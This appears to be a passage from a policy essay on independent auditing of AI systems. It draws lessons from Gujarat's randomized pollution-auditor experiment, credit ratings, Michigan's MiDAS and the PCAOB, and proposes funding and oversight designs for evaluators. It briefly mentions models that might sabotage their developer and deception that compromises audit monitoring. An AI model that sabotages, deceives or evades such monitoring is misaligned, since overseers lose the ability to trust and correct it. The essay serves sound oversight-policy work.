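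An organisation often decides for itself whether it needs an assessment. A New York employer can avoid an audit by giving its hiring tool slightly less weight in its decisions, and an EU developer can argue that its system performs only a narrow procedural task. Illinois uses thresholds of computing power and revenue, which are crude measures of danger but hard for a company to reinterpret.

Access and power rarely go together. METR has unusually broad access at Anthropic but can't stop a release. New York City can fine employers, but the auditors have no right to the data they need. EU authorities have both access and power, though they mostly use them after a system is on sale. Illinois also combines the two, but only to check whether a company meets the law's requirements and keeps its own promises.

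Laws also tend to penalize skipping an assessment rather than doing badly in one. New York sets no minimum impact ratio, and Illinois lets developers choose their own danger thresholds. Canada and the EU are stricter because officials there can refuse to approve a system or order a company to withdraw it.

### An experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

We can't tell from the AI cases whether auditors are lenient toward a company that chooses and pays them, because nobody has run the same audits under a different arrangement. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) made that comparison with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

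Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit an audit every year. For the plants in the study, a private auditor visited three times a year, sampled the wastewater and the boiler's emissions, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose certification. But the plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

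The economists worked with the regulator in 2009 and 2010 on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants and changed four things for them:

- **Selection.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not pick another.
- **Pay.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
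- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy.** In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put pollution within the legal limit. Many were just below it, where they would attract less attention than a suspiciously low reading. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on the plants assigned to them than on the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore came from the change in incentives, and not just from a change in which auditors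 did the work.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The fall was mainly in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was only slightly above.

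Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. The bonus came a year later, and the pollution that auditors reported jumped when it started, which suggests the bonus had a separate effect. There are also good reasons to think the changes depend on one another. An auditor can take a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checks. Back-checks are weaker if plants can still hire whoever is most lenient, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the sampling.

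In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research network J-PAL. Software now picks the auditor, so the regulator has no discretion either. Industry pays a fixed price for the audits, whereas the researchers had raised the money for the experiment themselves.

Gujarat's old audit system had several of the safeguards that US states are now introducing for AI auditors, including official approval and the threat of losing it. These safeguards did not prevent widespread false reporting while the plants chose and paid their auditors. California's registry could therefore work as designed and still not fix the main problem, which is that companies choose and pay their own auditors.

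The experiment is most relevant to New York's bias audits, because an impact ratio is a simple calculation that a second auditor could repeat from the same records. If the city assigned the auditors, paid them from a fund and had someone else check one audit in five, it would have a good chance of catching an auditor who used random numbers as scores.

The Gujarat approach is harder to apply to catastrophic risk. An engineer can check an auditor's reading by taking another sample from the same pipe, but nobody can measure the chance that a model will sabotage its developer, so there is no measurement to check METR's judgement against. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms to draw on in the first year of the experiment, while far fewer organisations can assess a leading AI developer.

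A regulator must also be willing to act on honest reports. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* reports that almost 10% of the plants had their water or electricity temporarily cut off in the year before the experiment. New York has enforced its hiring law far more weakly. Local politics helped too. 3ie, an organisation that promotes evaluations of development programmes, credits court supervision of the regulator, active citizens, and broad agreement among industry and auditors that the old audits weren't working, though there is no such agreement about AI.

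### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the securities the banks sold, including some backed by risky mortgages. A bank that did not get the top rating, AAA, from one agency could go to another, as Kalkar and colleagues describe. Investors relied on the ratings, but the securities lost their value when the housing market collapsed.

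The crash alone doesn't prove that the fees were to blame, since an honest agency could also have misjudged the housing market. Duflo and colleagues cite two more informative studies. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that the companies paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within a single agency, the internal monitoring team judged securities more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them.

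Connecticut's pilot is the closest parallel in AI, because companies could also shop around among the approved assessors. If a verified model caused harm and the state then withdrew the assessor's approval, people would already have relied on the verification.

Evaluators such as METR face different pressure for now. They don't issue grades, and no investor needs a good one from them before buying. Brundage and colleagues would like insurers and government buyers to ask for audits, which would give developers a stronger reason to get one. That demand would also make a lenient auditor more valuable, so who pays for audits matters more as audits become more useful.

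### How much an assessor needs to see

An independent auditor can still reach the wrong conclusion if the company controls the evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies with the most advanced models. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss |
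|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, tested through an API with its safety filters on and off, and a limited set of internal information | Differences between documents and practice, or anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Several systems in more depth, samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
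| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, and any process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks, tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

The higher levels protect partly against lying and partly against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, where an audit is right about the thing it examined but misleading about the company. The auditor might test a well-guarded public chatbot while the company runs a riskier model internally. Or the company might give the chatbot a new tool, or relax a filter, soon after the test. Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe system, and an auditor can learn little from a secure public product about how well the company protects the model itself from theft.

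Only some of the eight arrangements fit on this scale. ALTAI, Canada's AIA and the EU developer's self-check are not outside audits, and Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal auditors independent enough to count. New York's audits cover a different kind of product. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a management system, not the dangers of particular models.

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's embedded work at Anthropic has some features of AAL-2, including wide access to internal data, and an ongoing arrangement could come to resemble AAL-3. But AAL-3 also requires authority to examine anything, and nothing public shows that METR has this. At OpenAI, Transluce's six weeks with selected models are closer to AAL-1. Apollo's four months would be long enough for AAL-2, but its access would fall short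 if OpenAI shows it only part of one model's training.

An Illinois audit could reach AAL-2 if the auditor fully uses its legal right to evidence. One example conclusion for that level is that a company followed its own procedure before releasing a model, which is close to what the Illinois auditor must check.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 audits to become feasible by the middle of the year, and AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 if companies and funders invested soon. Their estimates were mostly about technology and procedures. The dispute between Apollo and OpenAI suggests that getting a company's permission may take longer.

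An evaluator also needs some control over the equipment. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African AI evaluation projects and found that teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, data or access to models were at most partly independent. They say an independent evaluator must be able to run and repeat the tests, keep assessing over time, and interpret the results freely. An evaluator who uses OpenAI's computers for a period OpenAI has agreed to would not meet this standard, even if free to draw any conclusion.

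### When the vendor has the data

Sometimes the organisation under assessment can't supply the evidence even if it wants to. In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to detect fraud. MiDAS compared claims with employers' filings and federal databases, then sent questionnaires to people it flagged. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) reports that the state's Auditor General later reviewed more than 22,000 findings of fraud and concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. A class action on behalf of about 3,000 people was settled for $20 million in 2024.

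The agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, to answer requests for data from its system. When the Auditor General asked for data, the agency did not provide it in a credible, complete and timely way, which impeded later audits. Kalkar and colleagues take this account from research by Escher, Banovic and Green. The agency had neither chosen nor paid the Auditor General, who therefore had the kind of independence that New York's auditors lack but still couldn't get the evidence.

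A deployer can reduce this problem by requiring access to data in its contract, as Canada's Directive requires departments to do in some circumstances. But a small employer may have little bargaining power over a large vendor. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the law to require developers to share information directly with whoever evaluates a system in use. They also want "insufficient evidence" to be a proper finding, because otherwise a company can improve its result by withholding unfavorable evidence. Brundage and colleagues would go a little further and have auditors draw negative conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as they already can in financial auditing.

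With good records, outsiders can learn much more than New York's audits show. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) describes an independent audit, based on five years of real decisions, of a public employment agency's system. The researchers could compare groups of applicants at each stage of recruitment and see whether the differences changed over time.

### Who oversees the assessors

Somebody also has to check that the assessors do their work properly. Kalkar and colleagues have designed a system for this in which companies pay for evaluations but can't choose the evaluator. If a law required outside evaluation of CV-screening tools, it would work roughly like this:

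1. A designating body approves IVOs for particular kinds of work. An IVO that is good at assessing classroom tutors would not automatically qualify to assess hiring tools.
2. Developers pay a compulsory fee into a common fund. The fee depends on the size of the company and the work involved. A fund administrator runs the fund under the designating body but with separate governance.
3. IVOs bid for each evaluation with a plan that states the question, the version of the tool, the people it affects, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee rejects inadequate plans before it compares prices. The developer can object to an IVO that has a conflict of interest, but it can't pick its favourite.
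4. If the developer refuses to hand over some of the evidence, it must propose an alternative. An arbitration authority then makes a binding decision.
5. The fund pays the IVO when it completes each stage of the work, whatever it finds.
6. The designating body reviews a selection of finished evaluations: some at random, some because the stakes are high, and some because of credible complaints. It can make an IVO redo poor work at its own expense, or withdraw its approval.

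If the developer disputes the findings, a panel of other IVOs can review them. The fund keeps a reserve to pay for this review, which neither the developer nor the original evaluator can block.

Kalkar and colleagues would also give different readers different versions of the report. The developer and the designating body would get the full report, as would a regulator or court if the developer had to fix something. An employer would learn how the tool performs on its own applicants but not the developer's trade secrets. Standards bodies and policymakers would get anonymized results combined from many evaluations. The public would get a short statement of what the IVO assessed, the overall result and its limitations. A job applicant would learn more from this statement than from a CE mark, but possibly less than from New York's tables of impact ratios.

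Much of the design comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It is a private nonprofit that decides who may audit, inspects audits and can fine auditors. Companies fund it through compulsory fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it.

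However, the fees fund the PCAOB, not the audits, and a listed company still hires and pays its own auditor. Three former chairmen of the Commission argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but lawmakers didn't adopt the idea. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no country or industry that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. The fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would do so, which makes it closer to the Gujarat experiment than to the PCAOB.

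Unlike the auditors in the Gujarat experiment, who earned more for accuracy, IVOs would earn the same as long as they followed their plan. This makes sense when nobody knows the right answer. Paying an IVO more for finding more faults would create the opposite bias.

Brundage and colleagues also want an AI equivalent of the PCAOB. Theirs could revoke an auditor's accreditation, would have many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and would ideally answer to several governments, so that no single government could control it. They leave open who should pay for audits, because there is little evidence on the alternatives. One option they like is having insurers pay, because insurers lose money if an assessment is too generous.

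A voluntary fund would be easier to set up but less secure. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's decisions on what users may post. Meta initially put $130 million into a trust for it and can't take the money back. But the Board still needs Meta to add more from time to time.

California and Connecticut have each given a government agency the job of approving IVOs, but neither state has a common fund, assigns evaluators or provides arbitration. Most of the other bodies in the design don't exist anywhere yet. A government that didn't want to create so many institutions at once could start with the parts Gujarat tested, and have an existing agency assign evaluators and arrange repeat checks.

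### Cost, scarce experts and trade secrets

Cost is a serious objection for small companies. Duflo and colleagues put the cost of Gujarat's reform at about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, its benefits at $7,300. The cheapest outside audit of a leading AI company would cost hundreds of times as much, and there is no comparable estimate of its benefits. A company with billions in revenue can afford this, but a start-up may not be able to. Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups might drop a product to avoid an audit. Kalkar and colleagues would limit the problem by charging small companies less and requiring an IVO only for riskier uses.

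A shortage of experts is harder to solve. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of the most advanced AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo had 15 to 20. These organisations also specialise. If only two of them can test a model for deception, assigning one at random is little better than letting the company choose, especially if one of the two already works for that company.

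The shortage also affects independence in ways that money can't fix. Evaluators and AI company staff often have friends in common and similar views about which risks matter, so an evaluator who takes no money from a developer may still share its blind spots. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics who already have many of the technical skills, and letting people without accreditation do limited parts of an audit. Kalkar and colleagues want teams to include people who know the setting, such as teachers for a classroom tool. Both ideas would bring in people from outside the current circle, but neither would produce enough evaluators quickly, so a law that suddenly required thousands of audits would probably lead to many bad ones.

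Companies also worry about their secrets, and every additional assessor is another person who could leak them. But they already show confidential material to financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar precautions, such as monitored devices and rooms on the company's premises. Software can also let an evaluator run a test without revealing the test to the company or the model to the evaluator. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, though only on small systems that weren't in use. The risk of leaks is a good reason to control how an assessor sees the evidence, but it doesn't justify letting the company alone decide what the assessor sees. This is why the arbitration authority is one of the more useful parts of the design.

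Some outside assessors will have no contract with the company they assess. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish more about their safety practices and outsiders can check it. They also want safe harbours, which would legally protect third-party evaluators who test in good faith. This would help researchers whom companies have not invited, and who are therefore the hardest for companies to influence.

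### Immature tests and false assurance

Even an honest, well-paid assessor with full access needs a test that works. Kalkar and colleagues compare AI evaluation with forensic science, where a laboratory can check that its staff apply a method correctly, but someone must separately check that the method measures what it should. They propose that research institutions check the validity of AI tests, and that IVOs be required to say when no reliable method exists. Brundage and colleagues add that formal standards usually take years to update, while AI can change within months. They suggest that standards set the aims of an audit but leave the methods flexible.

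Immature methods are a bigger problem for some claims than for others. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of AI risk to find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether a senior executive approved the results, or whether a hiring tool selects women less often than men. Governments could require outside checks of such claims now. Auditors can't check a claim that the risk of catastrophe is "very low" in the same way. An outside review of that claim is still worth having, but it is expert criticism rather than a measurement.

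That kind of mistake could make an audit worse than no audit. Investors who saw an AAA rating stopped asking what was in the security. Similarly, a customer might see that an AI product passed an audit and not ask what the auditor tested. An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing through an API found no evidence of a dangerous ability, but an advertisement could easily leave out how long the testing lasted.

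Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to state their level of assurance, and would have a finding expire when the system changes. Kalkar and colleagues would also require the assessor to list whatever the assessment left out. These rules would help an employer who reads the report on a hiring tool, but not a job applicant who hears only that the tool passed.

A pass also means little if nobody ever fails. The New York auditor with no published failures may have assessed only good tools, had clients who kept bad results private, or been lenient. Outsiders could begin to tell these explanations apart if they knew how many tools each auditor had assessed and how many had failed, including in unpublished audits. A designating body that received every full report could publish those numbers without revealing trade secrets.
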